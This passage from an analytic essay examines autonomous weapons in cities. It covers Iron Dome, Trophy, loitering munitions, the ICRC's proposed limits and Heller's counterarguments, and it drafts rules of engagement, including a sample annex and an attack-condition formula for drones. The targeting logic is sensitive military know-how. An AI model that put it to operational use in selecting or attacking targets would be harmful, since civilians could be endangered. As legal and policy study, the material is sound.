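Iron Dome, the Israeli system that has defended towns against rockets since 2011, builds a similar choice into its software. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Soldiers supervise the battery, though published descriptions differ on whether they approve each launch or can only stop one. In both cases, the map of places worth defending largely determines which rockets are intercepted. During the 2014 war, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel complained that the system treated Bedouin villages without official recognition as open ground. The radar may have tracked rockets heading for those villages correctly, and a supervisor with a few seconds to decide would have had no reason to question the map.

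Even the easiest targets produce false alarms. In March 2018, Iron Dome fired about twenty interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza, and the Israeli military blamed overly sensitive settings. Iron Dome's claimed success rate of around 90 percent is also disputed. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from videos of earlier fighting that many interceptors had missed the warhead. A rocket that loses its tail but keeps its warhead can still explode in a street.

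Trophy protects a single vehicle. Small radars on an Israeli tank detect an anti-tank rocket, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a spray of metal at it a short distance from the hull. The crew's only choice is whether to switch the system on. In 2011 Israel reported Trophy's first interception in combat, near Gaza, and its tank crews relied heavily on the system in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2023. In the 2023 war, opposing fighters found ways around it, such as dropping munitions from drones or placing charges on vehicles by hand.

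Trophy mainly endangers people walking beside the tank, who in a city include residents as well as the tank's own infantry. Its maker, Rafael, describes the risk to nearby soldiers as very low, but independent figures for crowded streets don't seem to be public. Where an ambush is likely, a commander can reasonably leave Trophy on and keep infantry away from the launchers, since a rocket that gets through endangers bystanders too. Leaving it on is harder to justify on a street full of shoppers with no sign of the enemy. American policy exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review, so the commander on the spot may decide alone.

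### Military vehicles and equipment

A tank, like a rocket, is military by nature, but it is harder to recognise and has people in and around it. The sensor has to match a shape or heat pattern that nets, smoke and parked lorries may partly hide. Recognising the type of vehicle does not always show which army it belongs to. In Ukraine, both armies drive tanks and troop carriers of the same Soviet designs. Armies also build ambulances on the chassis of troop carriers, and the law protects medical vehicles from attack.

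Suppose an officer activates a weapon intending to hit only one type of troop carrier. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon, or if the officer doesn't know what else might trigger it. Somebody therefore has to test the target profile against the vehicles that use the streets there, including rubbish trucks.

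The value of each strike can be just as hard to fix in advance. If a force launches several loitering munitions at the radars of one air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the officer may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. But if the munitions are used against separate vehicles across a district, the advantage of each strike has to justify the civilian harm that strike causes. The tenth carrier may matter much less than the first, but a profile gives both the same value.

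Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that chooses its own targets, since the 1990s. It circles over an area, detects the emissions of an enemy radar and dives at the source. A radar is unusually easy to recognise because it transmits its own signal, but that signal does not show whether the antenna stands on an apartment block.

A person still selects the target for most of the drones that have made Ukraine the usual example of autonomous warfare. The pilot of a small attack drone finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. Software then keeps the marked vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after jamming cuts the link. Because the pilot selected the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under either the American definition or the ICRC's.

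This capability is well established. Kateryna Bondar described it in detail in a March 2025 report for CSIS, which found that full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield. Her report gives hit rates of roughly 70 to 80 percent with such guidance and 10 to 20 percent without it, but these figures are less certain, because numbers of this kind come largely from developers and units with an interest in the technology. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, but the size of the order is not evidence of how often they hit their targets. Hit rates also don't show whether anyone was standing next to a vehicle when it was hit.

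Two claims from June 2025 go further. After its drones attacked bombers at Russian air bases, Ukraine's security service said that some had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route, and that the warhead went off when the drone reached its designated target. The attack did destroy aircraft, but the videos can't show which drones had lost their signal. Ukrainian military intelligence also reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. It based this partly on computer parts from captured drones, which are better evidence of what software the drone could run than of what it did.

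In a city, even the confirmed capability leaves a gap in human control. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can call it off for the last 25 seconds. A pedestrian can walk about 35 metres in that time. The tracker may also switch from a marked lorry to a bus that passes in front of it. An officer might accept these risks on a front line that civilians have left, but probably not in the shopping street.

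### Buildings and other things with two uses

A building is the easiest target to find, because a weapon only has to reach its known coordinates. But no sensor can detect the reason for attacking it.

Under the law, an object that isn't military by nature becomes a military objective only if its location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use, so a bridge that troops are about to cross can already qualify. But the attacker has to know what the enemy intends. When in doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian.

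The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to carrying passengers before a weapon strikes it. Suppose a drone programmed with the bus's target profile circles for two hours, and the army requisitions the bus for half an hour of that time. Its use makes the bus a lawful target for a quarter of the flight, but it looks the same for the other three quarters, so a better camera would not prevent the drone from attacking it then.

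The enemy may well intend to use the bus again that evening, which could make it a target by purpose. A commander with a reliable intercepted order might be able to justify an attack on that basis. But this judgement depends on one piece of intelligence about one bus, so it can't go into a profile that will match every bus on the route.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon attacking a building because it matched a profile, so the relevant experience comes from attacks that people planned. In February 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that planners had identified as a military command post. Hundreds of civilians were sheltering there for the night, and more than 400 people died. The bombs hit the intended building. Better weapon guidance since then has done little to prevent this kind of error, which comes from old or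 incomplete knowledge of who is inside.

A person should therefore approve each attack on such a target shortly before the strike, using fresh information. The force usually loses little by this, because hotels and bridges don't move and the time pressure that justifies automatic fire at a rocket is almost never present. A requisitioned bus is harder to deal with because it moves, but if it gets away, the force usually loses only an opportunity, as with other fleeting targets.

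### People

A weapon that attacks people has to tell a soldier from a civilian, a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering or badly wounded, and a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting from one who isn't. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking part, so a man may be a lawful target while he carries ammunition to a firing position and protected again once he has stopped.

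Some of these differences are hard to see in an image. In one ICRC example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to help the enemy, he is taking part in hostilities, but if he wants to sell the weapons, he is an ordinary thief and soldiers may not attack him for the theft. The ICRC also compares a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands with one who is about to bring a rifle to his shoulder, two movements that could look similar in sensor data. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or stumble towards the enemy for help.

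States disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among those that treat it as surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that treat it as a wish to negotiate. Engineers could handle this by having the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a white flag. Protecting an unconscious person, as the law also requires, would be harder because that person gives no signal.

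The only widely cited case of an autonomous weapon attacking people in battle is doubtful. A United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces fighting the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020 had pursued his convoys and retreating troops with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. But it did not identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed in such a strike.

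The maker, STM, had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. After the panel's report attracted attention, STM's chief executive told Nikkei that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the panel published nothing that refutes him. The report supports, at most, the claim that a weapon with an autonomous mode may have been used against soldiers. The ICRC cites the passage only in a footnote on trends in military development.

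Others have repeated the claim with varying care. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), writes that forces in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" for attack, which could be true even if no one had switched the mode on. He adds that both sides in Ukraine use such weapons, naming the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, but concedes in a footnote that people normally supervise both drones and that it is unclear whether either has been used fully autonomously.

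### Where the ICRC would draw the line

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. Its proposed ban covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon with a target profile that represents people. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, it would not cover a drone that targets tanks, even if the attack kills the crew.

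The main argument is that the user has to judge every possible strike at activation, so the target's legal status must be likely to last until the strike. A warship will still be a warship in an hour, but a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Swarms of these weapons that couldn't recognise surrender or wounds might leave no survivors, and using them could amount to a denial of quarter, which the law forbids.

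The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread. Police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups could misuse them. The ICRC compares them to mines. The 1997 ban covers mines that a person sets off, because most states had found fences, monitoring and time limits insufficient. It does not cover mines meant for vehicles. The ban on blinding laser weapons came before any army had fielded them, which made it easier for states to comply.

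The position paper would also restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which would matter more in a city than either of the limits above. The two clauses that the ICRC proposed to the expert group in August 2026 omit this restriction. Applied literally to weapons that fire without individual approval, the proposals would have the following effects.

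| Target | Under the two clauses | If civilians must also be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket over an inhabited part of Baghdad | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Troop carrier outside the pharmacy | Allowed, subject to existing law | Forbidden |
| Bus that is carrying soldiers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hotel that houses troops | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gunman at a third-floor window | Forbidden | Forbidden |

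A person could still approve an attack on any of these targets if the law permitted it. The right-hand column seems too strict for rockets, because an interception often protects the civilians beneath it. It makes good sense for the troop carrier. Under the two clauses alone, only the general rules on proportionality and precautions would protect the pharmacy's customers, and a drone that can't count pedestrians can't apply those rules.

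Limiting autonomous drones to objectives that are military by nature would put armies at a disadvantage. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in civilian vans and pickups and on motorcycles, all of which the drones would have to ignore. An enemy who knew this could move all its troops in such vehicles. But civilians flee in the same kinds of vehicles, so a target profile that included these vehicles would be wrong for a city anyway.

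### Heller's reply

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and argues that a human would understand her fear and hold his fire. Heller changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and the children are fifteen years old. He expects this soldier to make a serious mistake, which seems right.

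He also argues that the law depends less on reading minds than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so identifying one means recognising clothing. Surrender depends on visible acts, such as raising the hands or putting down a weapon, rather than on intent. Most direct participation in hostilities is also visible, such as firing or delivering ammunition at the front. An enemy who fakes a surrender would fool human soldiers too.

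This is a good answer to the claim that machines can never recognise surrender. It is weaker on the wounded, who may do nothing visible, and on uniforms in a war where fighters don't wear them. His evidence about recognition is also thin. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with about 95 percent accuracy, and another recognised certain types of weapon with nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy on clear photographs of clothes is a poor guide to how well a system would recognise a muddy figure in a doorway. The section on estimating danger to civilians covers what such an error rate means in a crowd.

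Heller accepts that a human would understand the scene better than a machine if the toy guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains them. He also accepts that machines will struggle to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but he doubts that soldiers do it well and expects more accurate weapons to cause less harm in the first place. If autonomous weapons eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do, he thinks the duty of constant care would require states to use them.

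Heller's most attractive argument is that a machine can risk waiting. A soldier who sees a man reach towards the ground may shoot because he fears for his own life. Heller thinks an autonomous weapon, "lacking an instinct for self-preservation", would almost certainly hold fire for longer and gather more information. This could save lives in a city, where many people reach for harmless objects such as telephones.

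But the weapon will wait only if somebody programs it to. The risk of losing an expensive robot can create pressure to shoot early, and so does the danger to soldiers when the robot is escorting a patrol. A loitering munition also has a limited battery, so a designer has to choose what it does if it must strike or crash within two minutes and the target is still uncertain.

The argument also supports remote control at least as well as autonomy. An operator who watches through a robot's camera from two streets away isn't in danger either, and can wait just as long, provided the link holds. Being safe doesn't guarantee patience, though. The people who ordered the Kabul strike in August 2021 were not in the path of the car they attacked, although they feared for the troops at the airport. Autonomy's only unique benefit is that the weapon can still exercise restraint when there is no link, but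 it could also be set not to fire at all in that situation.

### What evidence would decide between them

Part of the dispute is about how to interpret IHL rather than about evidence. In a 2021 report for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac distinguish two readings. The first is that the law regulates effects, so a force may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The second is that the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. The ICRC holds the second view, so a weapon with a perfect record would not meet all its objections. Heller's comparison of error rates matters most to those who hold the first view.

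For them, a fair test would put soldiers, remote operators and software through the same scenes in a mock town. Actors would surrender in unfamiliar ways, lie wounded, carry tools, and pick up rifles and drop them again. The soldiers would be tired and under simulated fire, as Heller would rightly insist, and the software would face streets and clothing its developers had never seen. Testers would count the protected people each group "shot" and the real attackers it missed, and measure how long each waited. Without the remote operators, who are also out of danger, testers could not tell whether the software did well simply because it was not at risk.

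The test would have to be large. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Three hundred perfect trials show only that the weapon probably shoots fewer than one in a hundred protected people. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about three thousand perfect trials. Repeats of the same few scenes wouldn't count as independent trials, because software that handles one staged surrender correctly will tend to handle copies of it correctly too.

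Testing the limit to military objectives by nature requires different evidence. Investigators could sample the objects that a target profile picked out in a real city and establish what each was doing at the time. The ICRC's rule would look too strict for short missions if requisitioned buses almost always turned out to be carrying soldiers, and too lenient if many of the objects identified as tanks were ambulances, wrecks or the force's own vehicles. For interceptions, investigators could match firing logs with hospital reports from the streets below.

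Governments could collect most of this without letting a weapon attack anyone, by running the software on recorded video and comparing its choices with what later became known. Militaries may have done so in secret, but no published study comes close to doing it. Heller's argument depends on a forecast that machines will one day do better than soldiers. Even if he is right, that is no reason for a commander to trust a particular weapon in a particular street today.

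## Writing rules of engagement for a weapon that selects its own targets

A commander who lets a weapon attack certain targets without individual approval has to set the limits in orders, usually in the rules of engagement (ROE). Drafters write ROE for soldiers, using terms such as "hostile intent" and relying on a trained person to apply them to each situation. When a weapon selects its own targets, no one is there to apply those terms, so the drafter has to decide in advance what a soldier would have judged on the spot.

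### How rules of engagement are built

Governments keep most operational ROE secret. The fullest public model comes from Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*. The four, serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, wanted rules that students from many countries could practise with, since none of them could show the others their own. (A revised version, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, followed in 2022.)

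The handbook is a menu of rules arranged in numbered series, each covering one activity and offering alternatives. In series 12, on protecting people outside the force, rule 12A prohibits force, 12B permits non-deadly force and 12C permits deadly force. The drafter picks one and fills in a blank, marked "SPECIFY", with the group of people it covers. In other rules the blank may hold a range, a nationality or a type of weapon. Other series cover self-defence (10, 11 and 13), force to accomplish the mission (20), targets (30), identification (31), zones (57) and warnings (60). No series deals with autonomous weapons, although series 80 to 82 cover land mines, cluster munitions and booby traps, and the next seven numbers are spare.

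Every set of ROE must include series on self-defence, protecting others, warnings and carrying weapons, even if a rule only prohibits something. In an armed conflict, it must also include series on targets and neutrals. The identification series is not compulsory. Cole and colleagues suggest it for air operations but not for land operations, perhaps because armies train soldiers to identify targets before they shoot. A drafter who copies land ROE for an autonomous drone could therefore leave out identification, the subject on which the drone most needs a rule.

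ROE also specify who may activate a rule. A senior commander can retain a rule, which stays inactive until that commander activates it for a single case, a period, an area or a mission. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. If they need more freedom, they send a request up the chain of command.

American forces start from standing rules of engagement, which apply to operations abroad until someone adds to them. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the 2005 version under the Freedom of Information Act. Commanders adapt these rules with numbered supplemental measures. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the defense secretary's approval, and commanders use measures 100 to 599 to limit force.

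Under the Sanremo approach, a commander must assume that anything the ROE don't mention is forbidden, apart from self-defence. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. If the ROE don't mention a drone's autonomous mode, an officer trained on the Sanremo model should therefore leave it off, while an American officer may turn it on, provided the drone has whatever approval Directive 3000.09 requires. A coalition that uses such drones ought to mention the mode in its ROE.

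Two other kinds of order usually accompany ROE. A targeting directive prohibits certain targets, for instance through a no-strike list, and can be stricter than the law by ruling out any attack likely to harm children. A tactical directive governs one type of mission or weapon. Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry who writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of a ban on long-range artillery fire unless the troops it supports can see the target. Soldiers seldom read any of these documents and instead carry a card with a short version.

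Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members as soon as they identify them. Against anyone else, they must wait for a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or for hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Rules that depend on what a target is suit an autonomous weapon much better than rules that depend on what somebody seems about to do.

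### Terms that need a person

Positive identification loses part of its meaning when software replaces the soldier. On a card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003, it meant reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. A drone's software produces a match score instead. In the scenario from The Cove about a ninety-second decision, the recommendation arrives with a confidence of 0.94. The score measures how well sensor data fit a stored profile. A tank whose crew has surrendered it, or a wreck that children are climbing on, may score as high as a tank about to fire. A drafter can require a minimum score but should not call it positive identification, because readers will assume that somebody has checked that the target is legitimate.

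Hostile intent is harder still. Cole and colleagues require both a capability and an intention. Sensors can find some evidence of capability, such as the outline of a rifle, but intention has to be inferred, and they warn that no checklist can settle it. Their examples of conduct that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances, include aiming a weapon, coming within weapon range, passing on targeting information and failing to respond to a warning. In a narrow street, residents walking home come within weapon range. A man on a balcony with a telephone may be reporting a patrol's position or making a personal call, and someone who doesn't respond to a loudspeaker warning may be deaf.

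Soldiers deal with this partly by shouting, signalling, putting a barrier in the road or firing a warning shot, and then watching the reaction. A drone with a loudspeaker could do some of this, but its software would still need a rule for what each reaction means. Under American policy, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous, which leaves even more to judgement. An engineer who defines "imminent" as within five seconds has written a new rule of engagement, probably without the authority to do so.

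The duty to use force by degrees also depends on having a range of options. The Sanremo list runs from presence through spoken warnings, physical pressure and batons to firearms. A loitering munition has one warhead, so its only options are to detonate or stay away.

Some rules are missing from the text. Boddens Hosang notes that ROE don't normally repeat that all force must be necessary and proportionate, because everyone understands that this applies throughout. That works for people who have had the training, but a weapon's settings contain only what somebody has entered.

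### Self-defence when nobody is aboard

American unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units, and mission ROE generally do not limit self-defence. The usual reason is that soldiers should not have to die waiting for permission. A drone has no one aboard, so this reason applies only if losing the drone would endanger someone else.

The Sanremo rules on property handle this fairly well. Force to protect an object counts as self-defence when its destruction would put people in danger, and deadly force requires an imminent threat to life. Otherwise the drafter must use a separate series of rules on protecting property. An uncrewed truck full of tents would not meet the test, but a robot that jams roadside bombs just ahead of a patrol might, because without it the next bomb could kill the soldiers behind it.

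The American definitions are wider. A hostile act includes force used directly to prevent or impede the mission or duties of US forces. If a shopkeeper fired a hunting rifle at a drone watching the shopping street, an officer could argue that the shopkeeper had impeded the mission and that the unit may respond with force, even with no American within ten kilometres. The released parts of the Department of Defense's standing rules don't settle whether the drone itself counts as part of "US forces", and much of the guidance on land and air operations is still secret.

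The nearest public guidance on defending uncrewed equipment concerns satellites. Under it, forces should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects and limit debris, and whoever controls a satellite may move it, turn it or switch it off without special authority. The same order makes sense for a drone over a street. The drone can climb or leave first, and a person can then decide whether the man with the rifle is a lawful target and worth attacking.

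Cole and colleagues say that when a commander sets a stricter limit on civilian harm than the law does, the limit generally applies to force used for the mission and not to self-defence. If engineers give a drone a "self-defence" function, its shots could therefore escape the limits the commander wrote for the city. A unit could even fly drones low to draw fire and let them shoot back, using self-defence to hunt people without anyone approving each target.

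A ban on automatic return fire would make it somewhat less risky for an enemy to shoot down drones, which can be expensive. But a person could still approve an attack on the shooter, so the ban gives up only the few seconds in which the drone might have fired first. When a robot is guarding soldiers, one of them could die in those seconds, and drafters should treat that case as defence of the soldiers.

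### Who the rules should address

If the usual terms fail, forces could change whom the rules address. In a 2021 book chapter, Boddens Hosang argues that the classic ROE concept can cope with autonomous weapons, but that forces may eventually have to move from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE. ROE and directives normally regulate a weapon's effects and when a force may use it, and leave its operation to training. A directive may forbid artillery fire without an observer, but it doesn't explain how to aim the gun. This division is hard to keep with an autonomous weapon, because the target profile and search area determine what gets hit. If an officer leaves those settings to technicians, the technicians choose the targets.

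The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the Sanremo menu already has series of rules for mines and booby traps. The main drawback is upkeep. A force with thirty kinds of drone could need thirty sets of rules, and a software update could make any set out of date.

Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy is more confident in the existing tool, rules of engagement (ROE). In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ROE suit military AI because they combine political, military and legal concerns and can change with each mission. They could specify where and for which tasks operators may use a system, and whether human control must be direct, shared or supervisory. They could also impose time checks, list targets to avoid, and set out when an operator must refer a decision upward or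 ask a lawyer. ROE could also specify whether an algorithm that develops new features needs a fresh legal review.

Most of this could go straight into the "SPECIFY" blanks, which is a strong practical argument for it. The weakest item is the idea that a system should flag unexpected events, because flags are useful mainly for events that engineers anticipated. A drone can report low fuel or a blocked camera, but if its software was not built to recognize a funeral procession, it may simply classify the hearse as a truck and report nothing.

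At a workshop in The Hague in November 2024, fifteen military, technical and academic experts had two days to draft rules of engagement for a hypothetical case, according to the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024). The organisers saw short instructions as an advantage, since many commanders can't make much use of a technical description of an AI system. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024) gives three reasons why a headquarters might forbid a system in some circumstances: nobody has tested it there, users under pressure of work will trust it too readily, or heavy reliance on it would damage public support.

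In the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), the experts kept ROE as the foundation but concluded that AI's complexity and unpredictability may call for separate, flexible directives for each context. This fits both Boddens Hosang's view that the weapon needs its own instructions and Vestner's view that ROE still matter. The remaining dispute is largely about who signs the limits and how quickly they can change. A directive is easier to revise when the software changes, but it may get less political attention. It seems best to put the limits that protect civilians in the ROE, where a junior commander can't loosen them, and the technical settings that implement those limits in a directive.

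The limits still have to be tested. Devitt's advance control directive, which a commander writes before an operation, includes a preparation process that is more useful than the medical comparison behind the directive. Devitt distinguishes systems that are hard to supervise because there are many of them, because they act too fast, or because almost nothing happens for days. In simulation, officers can slow down the fast systems to work through each decision, and speed up the slow ones so that rare events come close together. For a swarm, they can run the same mission many times with different risks and study how the results vary.

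An officer who has watched a drone attack the wrong truck in repeated simulations will write better rules than one who has only read about the weapon. But a simulation includes only the streets its designers thought of. Devitt offers a method for preparing a directive, but she does not say what it should forbid and leaves the legal and operational limits to each case.

### Putting the rules into software

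Once the limits exist, the next step is to program them into the weapon. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early design, the "ethical governor", in the late 2000s. It sits between the software that proposes a shot and the weapon, and allows the shot only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one order calls for it. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, likewise describes ROE as a framework that programmers can build into an AI system to confine it to set zones and tasks.

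A simple version for a drone looks like this:

Attack only if T and A and H and (*n* < *N*) and not P

T means the target's type is on the list, A means the target is inside the area, and H means the time is within the permitted hours. The drone has made *n* attacks so far and may make *N* in total. P stands for any event that should stop the attack, such as a civilian walking into view.

The first four conditions are fairly easy to program, though T is only as good as the recognition software. The scheme goes wrong with P, because if the drone fails to detect the civilian, the software records P as false, just as it would in an empty street. A soldier who can't see round a corner knows that a civilian might be there. The software can't represent that uncertainty unless somebody programs a third value, "unknown", and decides what the drone should do in that case.

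Drafters can avoid part of this problem by turning the prohibition round. Instead of "do not attack if civilians are present", they can write "attack only if an observer has confirmed within the last ten seconds that no civilians are present". Call that confirmation C:

Attack only if T and A and H and (*n* < *N*) and C and not P

Missing information no longer permits an attack, so the drone does not attack if a camera is blocked or the observer is distracted. The observer can still be wrong.

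Some suggestions go further and let software choose which ROE apply. Vestner thinks matching rules to situations is not overly complicated, as long as staff keep control of the substance, but he warns that oversight may become difficult if AI makes the rules more nuanced and quicker to change. But choosing the rules can also decide the outcome. If one set covers evacuated districts and another covers inhabited ones, whoever classifies a district largely decides how much danger its residents face.

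Proportionality is hard to encode for another reason. A program can multiply an estimated number of casualties by a weight and compare the product with a score for military advantage, but the law provides neither the weight nor the score, so somebody has to invent them. Both also depend on events that the weapon may have no data on. For example, destroying a tank at eleven brings much less military advantage if a ceasefire begins at noon. The practical solution is to encode limits so tight that a commander can judge the worst case before launch, and to leave all other decisions to a person.

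### What governments have changed in public

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how far governments have adapted their ROE. Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawful use, adherence to its values and controls proportionate to the risk. The Cove criticises the policy for not yet defining an operational standard for a commander who receives a target from an AI system, and suggests draft procedures that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. In another, the operator flags recommendations that rest on suspect data, which adds paperwork and a later review but does not stop the strike. Such a flag may be enough when a person is about to judge the target anyway, but it is too weak for a weapon that will attack by itself.

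American policy has moved towards fewer restrictions. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given commanders more freedom to authorise airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields, and in September 2025 he promised generals an end to overbearing rules of engagement. Neither the report nor the speech concerned autonomous weapons, but looser general rules also loosen the limits on anything that the drafter of rules for such a weapon doesn't address.

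### A one-page annex

Suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks to cross a freight yard at the edge of a city during the night. Trains stopped running three weeks ago, and most but not all residents have left the flats on the south side. The tanks will be visible between the wagons for only a few seconds at a time. A company has four loitering drones that can find and attack tanks without further approval, and an observer who watches the yard through a separate camera drone. The loitering drones have passed their reviews for use in cities. A dive on a target takes eight seconds, and the drone can turn away during the first six.

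The annex below uses spare numbers from the Sanremo menu, next to those for mines and booby traps. Its figures are invented. (The next section explains how to derive such limits from an estimate of the danger to civilians.)

| Rule | Subject | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 83A | Permitted targets | Drones may select and attack tanks of types X and Y. An operator must select any other target. |
| 83B | Area | Drone and target must both be inside the freight yard as shown on the map, and the target must be at least 150 metres from the flats. |
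| 83C | Hours | 01:00 to 04:00, for one night. |
| 83D | Number | Three attacks at most, one at a time. |
| 83E | Approval | The brigade commander retains this annex and activates it by a message that names the software version. Until then, autonomous mode stays off. Lower commanders may suspend the annex but not extend it. |
| 83F | Clearance | Drones may attack only while an observer can see the yard and holds down the clearance switch. A drone that has received no clearance for 30 seconds may not begin an attack. |
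| 83G | Pause | All attacks stop after every strike. They also stop if the observer sees a civilian, a medical vehicle, friendly troops or a sign of surrender, or if a drone turns towards anything that is not on the list. Only the company commander may resume them. |
| 83H | Self-defence | No drone may use force to protect itself. This annex does not limit the right of troops to defend themselves. |
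| 83I | Legal advice | The legal adviser checks this annex before activation and before any change. After a pause that involved civilians, medical vehicles or surrender, the company commander consults the adviser before resuming. |
| 83J | Expiry | 04:00, or earlier if anyone changes the software or friendly troops enter the yard. Another night needs a new assessment and a new activation. |

Rule 83A lists tanks because they are military by nature. It leaves out troop carriers because armies build ambulances on the same chassis. The list also depends on only the enemy using types X and Y. If the brigade's own side used them too, the list would have to be empty. The rule's second sentence still allows other attacks, but the drone can't choose them.

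The area in 83B applies to the drone as well as the target, so that a drone can't chase a tank out of the yard or attack from above the flats. Tall buildings interfere with satellite navigation, so the accompanying technical directive should make a drone that can't reliably determine its position behave as if it were outside the area. The 150-metre distance from the nearest home would need to cover stray fragments as well as a near miss.

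The hours in 83C should be based on what the brigade knows about the district. If the people remaining there start fetching water at five, attacks must end well before then. A later start would also lose some of the benefit of a curfew.

Rule 83D caps the damage from a repeated error. If the software mistakes a fuel wagon for a tank, it may make the same mistake with the next wagon. With a limit of one attack at a time, the observer never has to follow two dives at once. The fourth drone remains available for a target an operator selects.

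Requiring the brigade commander's approval is a compromise between a company commander, who may be too eager to switch the mode on under fire, and a minister in the capital, who knows nothing about the yard. The brigade commander understands the place and is far enough from the fighting to have time for the paperwork. Naming the software version ties the approval to a program that somebody has tested. Stating that the mode otherwise stays off avoids ambiguity in a coalition, whose members might interpret silence differently.

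Rule 83F supplies the confirmation C from the formula. The observer watches all the time and must keep the switch pressed, as a train driver does with a safety handle. Letting go sends the drones an order to stop. A tank here may be visible for three seconds, so the observer confirms the condition of the yard in advance and the drone chooses when to attack. If the tanks stood still, it would be better for the observer to approve each one, and the commander should choose that method.

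83G requires a pause after every strike because people may run out of buildings into the yard, and smoke may hide them. If one drone turns towards an unlisted object, all four stop, because they run the same recognition software and it has proved unreliable that night. A company commander has to restart them because the observer may be reluctant to admit that the last clearance was a mistake.

83H applies the earlier argument about empty drones. Its second sentence is included because troops might otherwise hesitate. If the enemy attacks the company, an operator can select the attacker and use a drone like any other weapon.

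The legal adviser should use the hours before activation to ask two questions that The Cove suggests, since they are of little use during an eight-second dive. The first is whether the target would be lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI. The second is whether the force's own ROE allow the attack, whatever standard a coalition partner built into the tool.

The expiry prevents an approval for one quiet night from becoming routine. The Asser Institute's *'Iterative assessment'* (2025) describes a proposal by Jonathan Kwik, who led the workshop in The Hague, to reduce civilian harm from successive deployments of military AI. Even with the same software, the yard will have changed by the following evening, and the company will have learned something about how the drones behave there.

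### A surrender, an ambulance and a lost link

At 02:10 a tank stops between two rows of wagons, and three soldiers climb out with their hands up. The law now protects the crew from attack, but their tank may still be a military objective. 83A therefore still permits the attack, and their surrender does not change what the drone does.

The observer has to provide the protection by letting go of the switch. A diving drone can turn away only during the first six seconds of its dive. If the picture and the stop signal each take half a second, the observer has five seconds to notice the soldiers and react. At night, through a thermal camera, raised hands may look much like soldiers climbing down to repair a track. Under the draft, the observer must recognise "a sign of surrender", which is too much to ask in five seconds.

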